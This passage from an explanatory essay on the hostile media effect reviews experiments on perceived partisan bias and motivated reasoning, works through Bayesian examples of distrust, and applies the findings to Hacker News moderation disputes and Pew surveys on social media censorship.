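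Distrust might explain why group membership affects perceived bias. *Explicating the Hostile Media Perception*, a University of Maryland dissertation, tested this in three experiments on a tax on sugary drinks and compulsory HPV vaccination. On the drinks tax, trust in the author accounted for the effect of the author's group, but only among more extreme partisans. On the vaccine, the author's apparent competence mattered instead. The dissertation concludes that distrust may be necessary for people to see hostile bias but isn't sufficient. These results are too inconsistent to show that trust is the general explanation.

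### Fox News and CNN in 2020

Experiments that change the name of an outlet often can't show whether a conservative distrusts a CNN story because of party loyalty or because of a low opinion of CNN formed long ago for other reasons. Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz tried to separate these causes in their two experiments, with 817 and 819 Americans. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Two or three weeks before the experiment, participants rated the bias of both channels and answered questions about the police or social distancing, so the researchers could adjust for those opinions.

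Each participant then read one short, neutral report of a real event, labelled as coming from Fox News or CNN. In the first experiment, the report described a police officer either killing a civilian or saving a civilian's life. In the second, it described people either protesting against social distancing orders or complying with them. Participants said whether the coverage had qualities such as balance, fairness and accuracy, and their answers gave a bias score from 0 to 4.

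The table shows how much the bias score rose for each step towards "extremely conservative" on a seven-point scale. A positive number means conservatives saw more bias than liberals did, and a negative number means liberals saw more.

| Story | Labelled Fox News | Labelled CNN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer kills a civilian | 0.022 | 0.168 | 0.146 |
| Officer saves a civilian | −0.105 | −0.051 | 0.054 |
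| People protest against distancing | −0.088 | 0.144 | 0.232 |
| People comply with distancing | −0.150 | 0.052 | 0.203 |

The last column shows the effect of the label, which was statistically significant for every story except the rescue and hardly changed without the adjustments for earlier opinions. For the protest story, changing the label from Fox News to CNN raised an extreme conservative's score by about 1.4 points more than an extreme liberal's (six steps of 0.232), a large difference on a scale of 0 to 4.

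Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz suggest that the rescue story was not controversial enough to provoke the effect. They may be right, but the difference between the two police results, 0.146 and 0.054, could easily be due to chance.

The protest story was also the only one in which both sides showed clear suspicion. Liberals saw more bias than conservatives under the Fox label, and conservatives saw more under the CNN label. In the story about the killing, liberals and conservatives rated the Fox version about the same. Participants were asked only whether the coverage was fair, not whom it favoured. A conservative who called the CNN report unfair probably meant unfair to conservatives, but the experiment didn't measure this. Average scores were about 1.5 out of 4, so most people didn't think the reports were very biased.

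The label made little difference to whether people would share the story on social media. It had a significant effect for only one of the four stories, the one about compliance, where more conservative participants were somewhat more willing to share the Fox version. If people will share a report they consider biased, their complaints of bias may not predict their behavior very well. But the study recorded only stated intentions, and people might also share a report to complain about it.

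### What this suggests about forums

Almost all of this research is about news, so applying it to forums is mostly inference. McLeod and colleagues mention an intermediate case, a 2008 study which found that partisans saw journalists who moderated political debates as hostile. These journalists had to keep order between the sides, as forum moderators do, but they also spoke to large audiences, so it isn't clear which part of the job made them seem hostile.

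In *The Politics behind Perceptions of Political Bias*, Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2017) argue that the pattern should extend to anyone people expect to be neutral, including judges, referees and government agencies. In their account, uninvolved people judge bias by which side a decision favours, while partisans judge it by whether the decision threatens their group. A decision is more threatening if it has a wide effect or if the group is already weak, so the account could explain the effects of both audience size and social status. They support the account by reinterpreting earlier studies, mostly of news, and don't test it on moderators.

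If Reid is right, users should see the most hostility where the moderators look like outsiders. A Reddit community for supporters of one party, with moderators from the same party, should produce fewer accusations of political bias than a site where the same staff moderate both parties. A supporter might take a warning from an ally as friendly advice, as the strong Democrats did with the film review. On Hacker News, dang says that many of his warnings go to people he agrees with, but those people usually can't tell that he agrees and may assume he is on the other side.

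Nieman Lab suggests that journalists who hide their politics may reduce perceived bias only up to a point, because readers also need to see them as one of their own. A moderator whose users disagree about nearly everything would find it hard to be seen that way. The moderator could appeal to a shared interest, such as programming, but Reid's reminder of a shared national identity reduced the disagreement only slightly.

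If audience size matters as much to forum users as it did to Gunther and Schmitt's readers, public decisions should provoke more suspicion than obscure ones. For example, removing a story from the front page affects what thousands of people see, so it should provoke more suspicion than removing a comment from a week-old thread, which affects hardly anyone. However, people can also resent a penalty for reasons unrelated to its audience. The user who could post only five comments a day suspected an agenda even though no one else could see the penalty.

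This makes it hard to predict what would happen if a forum published all its moderation decisions. More people would see each removal, which might make removals seem more threatening, but users would also have less reason to imagine secret ones. None of these experiments compared the two effects.

The same user will probably also be more suspicious in some threads than in others. Someone who accepts the removal of a rude comment about databases may see bias in the removal of an equally rude comment about Israel, because the thread about Israel has already reminded them of their side. Other users' comments could also remind them of it.

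## Is this motivated reasoning, or ordinary inference from a skewed view?

The partisans in the Beirut experiment predicted that the programme would turn neutral viewers against their side. This counts against motivated reasoning as an explanation for the hostile media effect, obvious as it seems, because people who reason toward comfortable conclusions should believe that neutral people agree with them.

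*Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) mentions the hostile media effect alongside research showing that people are too optimistic about how disinterested third parties will rule. The two findings are compatible if partisans think that any fair-minded person who knew the facts would agree with them, and that the programme leaves its audience without those facts. In that case, they are protecting the belief that their side is right, even if that means believing it is unpopular.

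### What someone could gain from seeing bias

One motive for seeing bias is to discredit an unwelcome source. *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (Little, 2019) offers a formal model of how wanting to reach one conclusion can distort related beliefs. For example, someone who wants to think well of a politician may decide that the newspapers criticising the politician are biased, because this makes the bad coverage easier to dismiss.

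Members of a side that keeps losing arguments on a forum can also blame bias, which is less painful than concluding that their arguments are weak. Believing that the forum is rigged may also help them rally allies, who might do more for a cause that seems under attack.

Complaining of bias can help a side even if nobody believes the complaint. MacCoun (1998) points out that calling a social scientist biased is rarely a neutral observation, because it can badly damage the person's credibility. Moderators also need users to think they are fair, so an accusation might make them more lenient towards the accuser's side in the next borderline case. Both sides then have a reason to complain, even if the moderation is fair. Such complaints are strategic rather than a product of motivated reasoning, though people who repeat an accusation often enough may come to believe it. Strategy doesn't explain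 the laboratory results very well, because students filling in a psychologist's questionnaire have no editor or moderator to pressure.

*Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) tested the common idea that people trust news more when it would make them happier, and found essentially no effect. It contrasts that idea with a second one, that people favour beliefs that make them look good or help them persuade others. If the second idea is right, "the moderators hate us" could be a motivated belief even though it is unpleasant.

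### Biased assimilation and its limits

The classic evidence that partisans judge evidence by its conclusion comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They chose 48 Stanford students, 24 firmly in favour of the death penalty and 24 firmly against, from 151 who had answered a survey about it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. They saw each study's result first, then its method and some criticisms.

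Supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study that found a deterrent effect at 1.5 on a scale from −8 to 8, and the other study at −1.6. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so the methods can't explain the difference. Afterwards, supporters reported becoming 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points less favourable, so the same mixed evidence had apparently pushed the two sides further apart.

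Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online and found a very similar pattern of ratings, but they reject the conclusion that mixed evidence drives people apart, because the original study had no control condition. When they randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for or against the death penalty, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. Earlier researchers who measured people's views before and after reading, instead of asking how much they had changed, had not found overall polarization either. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* describes such polarization as real but infrequent.

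The biased ratings are therefore much better established than the polarization. Partisans can rate an unwelcome study poorly and still be partly persuaded by it. Similarly, a forum user might call an opponent's comment worthless and still become slightly less sure of their own view.

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, explains how a wish could produce such ratings. In her account, people who want a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would convince a dispassionate observer, and they give up the conclusion if they can't. Their wish affects which memories and rules of judgement they look for without their noticing, so they think they have been objective. For example, someone who wants to believe they will do well academically may search their memory for past successes, without realising that a search for failures would have turned up plenty too.

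On a busy forum, someone who wants to blame the moderators can usually find a few removed comments by allies and a few rude comments by opponents that were left up. The same user would struggle to make the case if nearly all the removed comments came from the other side. In Kunda's account, then, the evidence partly limits what motivated users can conclude, so accusations of bias should be more common where the evidence is ambiguous.

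*Bayesian or biased?* reports little evidence that clever people are more biased, as they might be if motivated reasoning depends on skill at building a case. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up with political beliefs closer to those an unbiased calculation would have given them.

The meta-analysis by Ditto et al. covered 51 experiments with more than 18,000 people. It included only experiments that used closely matched information differing mainly in which side it favoured. Ditto and his co-authors focused on how people judged the quality of that information, because prior beliefs can legitimately affect whether people accept its conclusion. Even so, they acknowledged that explanations based on prior beliefs are very hard to rule out.

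Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the standard experimental designs often can't show that a political motive caused the bias. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) explain in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that people often already believe what they want to be true. A supporter of the death penalty may want it to deter murder and also believe, from earlier reading, that it does. A study that finds no deterrent effect conflicts with both the wish and the belief, so if the supporter rates the study poorly, we can't tell which one caused the low rating.

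### Distrust without a motive

People often doubt a source for reasons unrelated to their wishes. If a thermometer reads 40 degrees in a snowstorm, they doubt the thermometer. Partisans who distrust a news report reason the same way. They start with a belief that their past evidence supports. They know that some sources are slanted, and that a slanted source is more likely than a fair one to contradict the truth. So when a source contradicts their belief, they can reasonably trust it less.

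Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much less. Suppose a fight breaks out at a football match and the referee's report blames both teams equally. Before reading it, fans of each team were 90 per cent sure that the other team started the fight, and saw a 10 per cent chance that both were to blame. They were also 80 per cent sure that the referee was fair, and saw a 20 per cent chance that he was biased against their team. They assume that a fair referee would describe the fight correctly nine times out of ten, and that a biased one would write "both to blame" nine times out of ten, whatever had happened.

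If the referee is fair, the fans expect him to blame both teams with probability

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

The first term covers an honest mistake about a fight that the other team started, and the second a correct report of a fight that both teams started. If the referee is biased, the probability is 0.9. The fans' trust in him after they read the report is therefore

(0.8 × 0.18) ÷ (0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.44

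One balanced report has reduced the fans' trust in the referee from 80 to 44 per cent. Fans of the opposing team make the same calculation from the opposite starting belief and get the same answer, so both sides think the referee is probably biased against them. They could all reach this conclusion without wanting it to be true. But at least one side must have started with inaccurate beliefs, because each was 90 per cent sure of a story incompatible with the other's.

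The same calculation should also make the fans less sure about the fight. Their confidence that the other team started it falls from 90 to 72 per cent, because the referee might be right. If two more officials then blame both teams, and their mistakes and biases are independent of the referee's, the fans' beliefs should change as follows:

| Officials who blame both teams | Belief that the other team started it | Trust in each official |
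|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% |
| 1 | 72% | 44% |
| 2 | 43% | 59% |
| 3 | 18% | 71% |

The first report makes the fans suspicious, but when further reports agree with it, the fans are more likely to have been wrong about the fight, and they regain most of their trust. Reasonable distrust should therefore fade when enough independent sources agree. Someone who concludes that every newspaper, referee and moderator is biased needs a reason to think they all have the same bias.

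Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, go further and argue that people who evaluate mixed evidence without bias can still move further apart in their views. This means that polarization alone would not prove that the students of 1979 were reasoning badly, though the argument concerns only what is possible and doesn't show that they reasoned well.

### When the inference goes wrong

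The fans' calculation is reliable only if the 90 per cent they started with is. Suppose they had begun at 50 per cent, with no opinion, and then watched three video clips, each twice as likely to exist if the other team started the fight. Those clips would give odds of 8 to 1, or about 89 per cent. But if fellow fans share only clips that make the other team look bad, and such clips would turn up after any fight, the clips are almost no evidence of who started this one. The fans should still be at 50 per cent, and the referee's report should reduce their trust in him only to about 69 per cent.

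Hutmacher and his co-authors make a general objection to the claim that partisans are being rational. They argue that weighing new evidence against old makes sense only if people gathered the old evidence sensibly, and that there is reason to think people actively choose which sources to trust. For example, a forum user may learn about moderation mostly from angry allies. Each removal they hear about may be real, but nobody tells them when the moderators protected their side.

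People can also count the same evidence twice. If the fans stay 90 per cent sure about the fight but treat a second copy of the referee's report as new evidence of his bias, their trust in him falls from 44 to 14 per cent. This is easy to do online, where ten users may post screenshots of the same removed comment and a reader may remember ten removals.

A subtler mistake is to use a belief to discredit a source without letting the source affect the belief. The fans make this mistake if they decide that the referee is biased but are still 90 per cent sure that the other team started the fight. They will then treat the next official the same way, and the recovery shown in the table will never happen.

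Even a reader who avoids these mistakes might still be called biased. Hutmacher and his co-authors point out that some researchers think people should judge a study's methods independently of whether its conclusion seems likely. By that standard, anyone who marks down a study for its surprising result is biased, however carefully they formed their earlier opinion. Experiments can't settle whether people ought to follow that standard, because they only show how people actually judge studies.

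### Naive realism and the bias blind spot

Pronin and her co-authors describe a habit, which they call naive realism, that makes the starting belief especially hard to shift. People assume that they see the world as it is, and expect other reasonable people with the same information to agree. When someone disagrees, they attribute it to something about that person, such as ignorance, selfishness or too much exposure to propaganda.

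In the referee example, a complete naive realist starts out 100 per cent certain of their view of the fight, instead of 90. The first report cuts this fan's trust in the referee to 31 per cent, and further reports can't restore it because the fan has ruled out being wrong. The fan will be just as suspicious of every other official who gives a balanced account.

People may admit that they could be biased and still fail to find the bias. Pronin and her co-authors give the example of someone who wonders whether they like a colleague's plan only because they like the colleague. They examine their thoughts, find sensible reasons for the plan and no trace of favouritism, and feel reassured. But a bias need not leave any trace that people can find by examining their thoughts. People also trust their own self-examination much more than other people's, which helps to produce the bias blind spot, the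 tendency to see more bias in others than in oneself.

In a dispute over a removed comment, the user and the moderator may each know that they acted in good faith. Each has looked inward and found nothing wrong, but both could still be biased even if they are honest, and neither has much reason to accept the other's word.

Pronin and her co-authors accept that the blind spot may flatter people, but argue that it is not just self-flattery. This gives another answer to the difficulty about neutral viewers. Partisans who think they are simply seeing the facts will expect a programme that presents something else to mislead people, whether or not they want it to.

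The blind spot also affects how political opponents see each other. Ditto and his colleagues asked 951 visitors to a research website how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Supporters of each party thought it described the other party much better than their own. A meta-analysis by the same researchers found hardly any difference in how biased the two sides were.

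Reins and Wiegmann, in *Actual and Perceived Partisan Bias in Judgments of Political Misinformation as Lies*, measured both partisan bias and people's expectations of it. In their second experiment, 320 Democrats and 320 Republicans read about a fictional Democratic or Republican politician who deceived an interviewer, either by lying outright or by saying something literally true but misleading. In random order, participants judged whether the politician had lied and predicted how Democrats and Republicans would answer.

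People were slightly more willing to call a politician a liar if the politician belonged to the other party, but they expected their opponents to be far more partisan than that. For the misleading statements, Democrats predicted that Republicans' ratings of the two parties' politicians would differ by 2.4 times the typical spread of the ratings, and Republicans predicted a gap of 1.6 times for Democrats. The actual gaps were small for both parties.

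Participants also overestimated the bias of their own party's members, though usually by less, so dislike of opponents can't be the whole explanation. People may expect others in general to be partisan. The deceptions concerned fairly neutral subjects, such as unemployment figures, so the real bias might be larger on a subject like abortion. Still, someone who expects this much partisanship from ordinary people will probably expect it from a moderator too, and may blame it for an ambiguous removal.

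### Underdog bias

In a 2025 essay, the writer Richard Ngo proposed that the hostile media effect is related to a broader tendency he calls "underdog bias". He thinks people usually underrate their own side's power and overrate their enemies' power. Regulators, for example, see themselves as short of money and up against rich industries with lobbyists. The companies see themselves as struggling against competitors and at the mercy of officials who can tie them up in rules or block a takeover.

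Ngo's explanation is partly about information. People constantly run into their own limits and know about their allies' quarrels, but they see much less of their opponents' difficulties. This resembles the headwinds/tailwinds asymmetry and would not require any motive. The two sides may also draw the boundaries of a conflict differently. Israel is much stronger than the Palestinians, but many Israelis compare it with a region of larger, often hostile neighbours, so both sides can point to a real disadvantage.

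He also considers what people might gain from feeling like underdogs. They might attract sympathy or frighten their own supporters into action, as campaigns do when they email warnings that the other side is about to win. But he notes that people who think they are losing might instead give up or change sides. His best guess is that people in early societies could rarely leave their group, so fighting harder was the only useful response to being weak. He calls this very speculative, and the essay offers examples rather than experiments.

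One reader replied that two sides can be equally afraid without being equally right, because sometimes one really is weaker. Ngo had already allowed that the groups in his examples had some justification and might be right to fear their opponents. The reply still matters when someone uses the idea against a particular complaint. A side that writes only 30 per cent of a forum's posts is the underdog there, even if its party runs the country. To show that its members are biased, someone would have to measure their power and find that they had underestimated it.

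### Telling motive from inference

To show that a motive affects people's trust in a source, researchers need a case in which an unmotivated person would have nothing to infer. Thaler (2020) devised one in *The Fake News Effect*. He asked Americans factual questions with political overtones, such as the murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. For each question, they gave a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

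A message then told them that the true answer was higher or lower. It came from one of two sources chosen at random, one that always told the truth and one that always lied. Participants had just said that "higher" and "lower" were equally likely, so neither message should have changed their view of which source had sent it. However, they rated messages that suited their party as 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. The gap was larger among stronger partisans and appeared on eight of the nine political topics.

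This is good evidence that wishes can affect trust even when prior beliefs give no reason for it. Participants could earn a bonus for accurate answers, so answering out of party loyalty could cost them money. *The Fake News Effect* also reports that participants changed their original guesses more readily after messages they welcomed, which suggests their answers were sincere. But 9 points is a moderate effect, and people rarely encounter a source they know nothing about except one sentence.

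Another way to test for motivated reasoning is to change what people want without changing what they know. Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that most scholars now think a successful test must do this, though he argues that nobody had yet managed it cleanly. *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* reports two experiments in which researchers randomly assigned identities to 1,411 people. The groups did not differ in what they knew beforehand, but participants still more readily accepted claims that suited their new identity.

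Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested for motivated reasoning by varying the order of information. A person who follows Bayes' rule should reach the same conclusion whatever the order. But if learning which side to support makes people want a particular conclusion, those who learn it first may interpret everything else differently. In the first experiment, participants learned which party's politicians supported a real ballot proposal either before or after reading reasons for or against it. The endorsements strongly influenced participants, but the order made no difference.

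In the second experiment, the researchers told participants to argue for or against a proposal. Those who had to argue for it were more likely to say they would vote for it than those who had to argue against it. The difference was about 7 per cent among participants who learned their side after reading the information, and nearly 12 per cent among those who knew it from the start. Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may produce more motivated reasoning than party loyalty does.

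The first result does not rule out party motives, since both parties had members who supported the proposals, and participants may not have cared much about the proposals. The second seems particularly relevant to forums, where many people read a thread to argue in it. If arguing has the same effect there, users who post comments should see more bias than equally partisan users who only read. To test this, researchers would need to assign people at random to post or only read, because people who already feel mistreated may be more likely to post.

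Motive and inference can also work together. In a 2024 study that Hutmacher and his co-authors describe, Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto asked people whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. Participants then judged the methods of an invented study, some knowing its results and others not. Both their prior beliefs and their wishes biased their judgments. This design does not separate the two completely, since people's support for a policy may shape their belief that it works, and vice versa.

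None of these experiments concerned forum moderators, but researchers could adapt them. The table compares what a purely motivated user and a purely Bayesian user would be expected to do.

| Test | Motive alone | Inference alone |
|---|---|---|
| Assign people to a side at random, with no new information | They start to see moderation as biased against that side | Their view of the moderation stays the same |
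| Tell people which side they will argue for before or after they read the moderators' decisions | They see more bias if they know their side first | The order makes no difference |
| Show them several independent reviews that find the moderation fair | They distrust each reviewer in turn | They become less sure that the moderators are biased |

Strategic complaint needs a different test, because people who complain strategically should do so less when nobody who can act on the complaint is listening. Researchers could ask users what share of removed comments came from their side, once in a public thread that the moderators read and once in private with a payment for accuracy. If someone answers "all of them" in public but guesses 55 per cent in private, the public complaint was probably meant to pressure the moderators.

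## What does online discussion show about bias seen from both sides?

In the experiments, researchers chose the material and asked people whether it was biased, but forum users raise the subject themselves. Hacker News users have done so for years, and the moderator dang keeps links to old accusations to show the next person who makes one.

### The Hacker News complaints

Around the end of 2024, dang quoted three recent descriptions of Hacker News: "a haven for alt-right trolls and hateful abusers", "the libertarian tech bro site" and "The HN crowd is far right". These all seem to come from people who dislike the right, but he said that many other users complain of the opposite. In 2020 a user had told him that the users and moderation were far more conservative than any poll suggested. In a 2025 *Ask HN* post, someone asked whether the site was pro-fascist. One person replied that a sizable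 part of its members were "disturbingly racist". Another, mikece, thought the site was quite the opposite of pro-Trump.

An exchange from 2021 shows how hard it is to settle such a dispute with examples. A user called monopoledance complained that left-leaning arguments got nowhere on the site, and dang answered with links to three complaints from the other side. The user saw no sign that any of them had been downvoted or killed, and replied, "It is not both sides." Other users had downvoted all three and the site had killed them, but dang had just revived them so that people who followed his links could read them. The user granted that point but suggested they agree to disagree about the rest.

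Dang conceded in the same thread that his psychological explanation might be wrong, but he was sure of his observation that each camp denies its own influence and thinks the other controls the site. The record supports part of this, since people made opposite accusations against the same forum from at least 2020 to 2025, and the originals are public.

The examples dang gives can't show that the two kinds of complaint are equally common. If 95 out of 100 came from the left, he could still produce a few from the right. He is also the person accused of bias, and he decides which complaints count as examples. In the November 2025 exchange about uneven moderation, dang told a user that people on the opposite side felt just as strongly that the moderators were against them. He said he could tell this without knowing the user's side or even the topic. But the user, potsandpans, had called the moderators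 biased without saying against whom, and asked, "Who is my enemy that you've invented here?" Dang had confused potsandpans with another commenter. If he counts complaints like this one as "the mods are against my side", the pattern will look more regular than it is.

The record also doesn't show how many users are satisfied. Some of them posted in *Tell HN*, the 2025 thread that introduced tomhow, where one called Hacker News the best forum on the internet and gave its moderators much of the credit. They may not have been strongly committed to any side. But in the dispute over Israel that same year, dang wrote that people with strong passions "always" feel that moderators are against them, and soon after, a user with strong feelings about Palestine told him, "I cannot respect you enough". Dang had already joked that he wasn't immune to "always" himself. That user is a counterexample to "always",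 but nobody knows how many others there are.

Some complaints are also more measured than the ones dang quotes. The blogger melashri objected to racism against Muslims on Hacker News and thought dang was not controlling it well, especially during wars in the Middle East. But melashri also wrote that in normal times such comments are rare and other users usually flag them. Someone who had formed a fixed impression from a few bad comments would probably not distinguish between wartime and normal times.

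### The dispute about AI

The 2026 exchange with johnfn is a harder case for dang's explanation. Johnfn found the hostility towards AI enthusiasts more personal than the old attacks on TypeScript, although he had strong feelings in both disputes. If strong feelings alone created that impression, the TypeScript dispute should have created it too.

johnfn may be remembering the old dispute over TypeScript as more civil than it was. The one attack he recalled in detail was a programmer's remark that good engineers don't make the errors TypeScript catches. That comes close to insulting the ability of anyone who finds it useful, and johnfn wrote that he still wanted to throttle the man.

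He wanted the moderators to remove derisive comments faster, including those from his own side, such as AI enthusiasts telling people they will become obsolete. He said he enjoyed comments that told him he was completely wrong and gave sources, but he disliked those that said only an inexperienced person could hold his view.

In his answer, dang said that more people feel more intensely about AI. This could mean that johnfn notices more insults, or that angrier people write more of them. If they do write more, his impression is partly accurate. Counting the personal attacks in a few hundred comments from old TypeScript threads and recent AI threads would help distinguish these explanations, but neither of them had a count.

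### When nobody replies

Many users suspect the moderators of acting in ways they can't see. In *Ask HN*, jannesblobel asked whether anybody understands how Hacker News works, since it felt "oddly opaque" and it was hard to tell luck from anything repeatable. Marius (2025) was more suspicious in *The Mysterious Forces Steering Views on Hacker News*. He hesitated to publish because he didn't want to look like a paranoid conspiracy theorist, but went ahead after what he said he had repeatedly witnessed on the site.

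Users commonly suspect shadowbanning, in which a site hides someone's posts from others without telling the author. Around 2025 a user told dang that leaving a conversation where nobody would find it amounted to the same thing. Dang thought the user was right about the effect but didn't know what he could do about it. He said that most people, himself included, don't see most of what others post on Hacker News.

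The author of an ignored comment therefore sees much the same thing whether the site hid it or nobody cared. Suppose a user thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the site is hiding all their comments, and that 60 per cent of their comments would get no reply anyway. Hidden comments never get one. After ten unanswered comments in a row, Bayes' rule gives

odds of hiding = (0.05 ÷ 0.95) × (1 ÷ 0.6)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 8.7

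or a probability of about 90 per cent. Now suppose the user's comments are duller than they think, and 90 per cent of them would go unanswered anyway. Replacing 0.6 with 0.9 brings the probability down to 13 per cent. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the conclusion depends heavily on how interesting people believe their own comments to be. It also depends on the 5 per cent, which they have no good way to estimate.

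Users who are right that a site penalised them may still be wrong about the reason. If someone mostly argues about politics, some of their ignored comments will be political, and they may blame their politics when the site was penalising rudeness or frequent posting.

Outsiders can no longer use Hacker News's public data feed to count which side's posts disappear. In a comment that Willison (2024) quoted, dang explained that the site had removed dead posts, and eventually flagged ones, from the feed because some programs were displaying them as ordinary posts. He found it painful to see all that "toxic waste" under the site's name, a reason that had nothing to do with hiding bias.

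Telling people that their post was removed does not necessarily satisfy them. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites a survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed. Only 18 per cent thought the removal was appropriate, 37 per cent did not understand the reason for it, and 29 per cent felt frustrated. Because the survey covered only people who had lost a post, it is weak evidence of what Reddit users in general think, but it suggests that many people have to guess why their posts were removed.

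### Where the pattern is lopsided

Surveys of the general public include the people who never complain. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked several times whether social media companies intentionally censor political views they find objectionable. In 2018, according to Fortune's *72% of Americans Say Facebook and Twitter Actively Censor Political Views* (2018), 85 per cent of Republicans and 62 per cent of Democrats thought so. Axios' *Most Americans think social media platforms censor political viewpoints* (2020) reported that two years later the figures were 90 and 59 per cent. (Pew's party figures include independents who lean towards each party.)

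Majorities on both sides thought it likely that platforms censor views, but this does not show that both sides felt targeted. The question did not specify whose views, so a Democrat could say yes while thinking of posts by Republicans. Democrats were also less certain than Republicans. In 2020, according to VentureBeat, only 19 per cent of Democrats thought censorship "very" likely, while 40 per cent chose "somewhat".

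Asking which side benefits is more informative. In Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Think Social Media Sites Censor Political Viewpoints* (2020), Republicans were far more likely than Democrats to say that big technology companies favour liberals over conservatives. That is at least a relative hostile media effect, but it does not show that Democrats thought the companies favoured conservatives. The two-sided pattern that dang describes on one website may therefore not hold for Americans' views of big technology companies.

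The picture had changed by the summer of 2026, at least on a different question. St. Aubin (2026), in *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much Power*, reports that 69 per cent of Americans thought social media companies had too much political power and 55 per cent thought news organisations did. The survey questioned 3,488 adults in June. *Most Americans say social media companies have too much political power* (2026) gives the answers by party:

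| Has too much power in politics | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Social media companies | 71% | 69% |
| News organisations | 69% | 43% |

The parties now nearly agree that social media companies have too much power, though they are still divided over the news. But someone could think a company is too powerful even if it treated both parties alike, so this agreement doesn't show that both see bias.

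Republicans seem to account for most of the recent change in opinion about social media companies' power. PR Daily's *By the Numbers* reports Pew's 2024 figures, in which 84 per cent of Republicans and 78 per cent of all adults said the companies had too much power. The Republican figure has since fallen by 13 points. If Republicans made up about half the 2024 sample, everyone else must have averaged about 72 per cent, close to the Democrats' 69 per cent in 2026.

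Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, renamed it X and relaxed its moderation, but 84 per cent of Republicans still thought social media companies too powerful two years after the purchase. That share fell later, after Meta replaced its professional fact-checkers with community moderation in 2025 and Donald Trump returned to office. It is unclear from the timing whether changes at the platforms or Trump's return explains the fall.

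An older trend is a little more consistent with Musk's purchase having shifted opinion. MediaPost's *Pew Finds Republicans And Democrats Agree On Something* reports that the share of Democrats who thought social media had mostly hurt the country rose from 53 to 59 per cent between 2020 and 2024, while Republicans became somewhat less negative. This question wasn't about bias either, and many other events in those four years could have affected the answers.

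Views of the press have also moved with politics. Pew's September 2026 report *How Americans think about news censorship in the U.S.* (St. Aubin, 2026) found that substantial shares of adults think the government, news organisations and social media companies intentionally keep news from the public. *Americans value press freedom, but new surveys show support for restrictions* (ABC News, 2026) reports that 44 per cent thought the press had become less free under Trump's second administration and 12 per cent thought it had become freer, and that levels of worry differed greatly between the two parties.

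The earlier Pew Research Center headline *Americans remain concerned about press freedoms, but partisan views have flipped since 2024* suggests that people's concern depends partly on who is in power. That isn't necessarily bias, because the administration has sued news organisations and taken official action against them, and people who changed their minds may have been responding to these events.

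### Disagreements about what to remove

Part of the lopsidedness may come from different ideas about moderation itself. Roll Call's *Republicans dislike social media fact-checking, Democrats welcome it, survey says* (2020) reported that 73 per cent of Democrats approved of platforms labelling elected officials' posts as inaccurate or misleading. People who object to such labels on principle will find more to object to on any platform that uses them, whichever party's posts it labels.

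Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, tested three possible explanations for why Democrats and Republicans disagree about misinformation: they disagree about which claims are false, they want to protect falsehoods that help their own side, or they disagree about whether platforms should remove falsehoods at all. The researchers showed people false headlines that suited one party or the other. They found some evidence that Democrats protected their own side's headlines, but much stronger evidence of a disagreement about removal. Even when Republicans agreed that a headline was false, they were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed and more than twice as likely to call removal censorship.

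The two parties judge removal by different standards. If more Republicans than Democrats regard removing falsehoods as censorship, Republicans will report more censorship even on a platform that removes both parties' falsehoods equally.

The parties are closer on hate speech than they realise. In December 2023, during the Israel-Hamas war, Solomon, Hall and colleagues asked 3,357 Americans what they would do if they ran a social media platform (*Illusory interparty disagreement*, 2024). Each participant read descriptions of four sets of posts, which varied randomly in their target (Black, White, Jewish or Palestinian people), their severity, and their author's party and position (private citizen, elected official or professor). Participants decided whether to remove the posts and whether to suspend or ban the account.

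They removed 60.4 per cent of the posts against Black people, 58.6 per cent of those against Jews, 54.8 per cent of those against Palestinians and 54.6 per cent of those against White people. Republicans and Democrats both gave Black and Jewish people more protection than White people. Only Democrats also gave Palestinians more, which was the clearest disagreement about targets. Neither party was harsher on authors from the other party, although many users accuse moderators of this.

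The parties did disagree about how much to remove. Democrats were about 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to act against most kinds of post, including posts by Democrats and posts against White people. The gap reached 24.9 points for removing posts that called a group less than human.

Participants then predicted what a typical member of each party would do. Their guesses about the other party's removals went wrong in a pattern:

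| Target of the posts | Democrats' guesses about Republicans | Republicans' guesses about Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| White people | Too high | Too low |
| Black people | Too low | About right |
| Palestinians | Too low | About right |
| Jewish people | Too low | Much too low |

Someone who makes these mistakes could easily misread a moderator. In the experiment, the typical Democrat was more likely than the typical Republican to take down a hateful post about White people, but a Republican who sees that such a post is still up may think a Democratic moderator chose to leave it there.

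People may behave less fairly on a real forum than when judging invented posts for a survey. Solomon and colleagues think their design reduced the temptation to give respectable answers, but they can't rule out that temptation. They left out many groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants, and did not ask whether participants thought any actual platform was biased.

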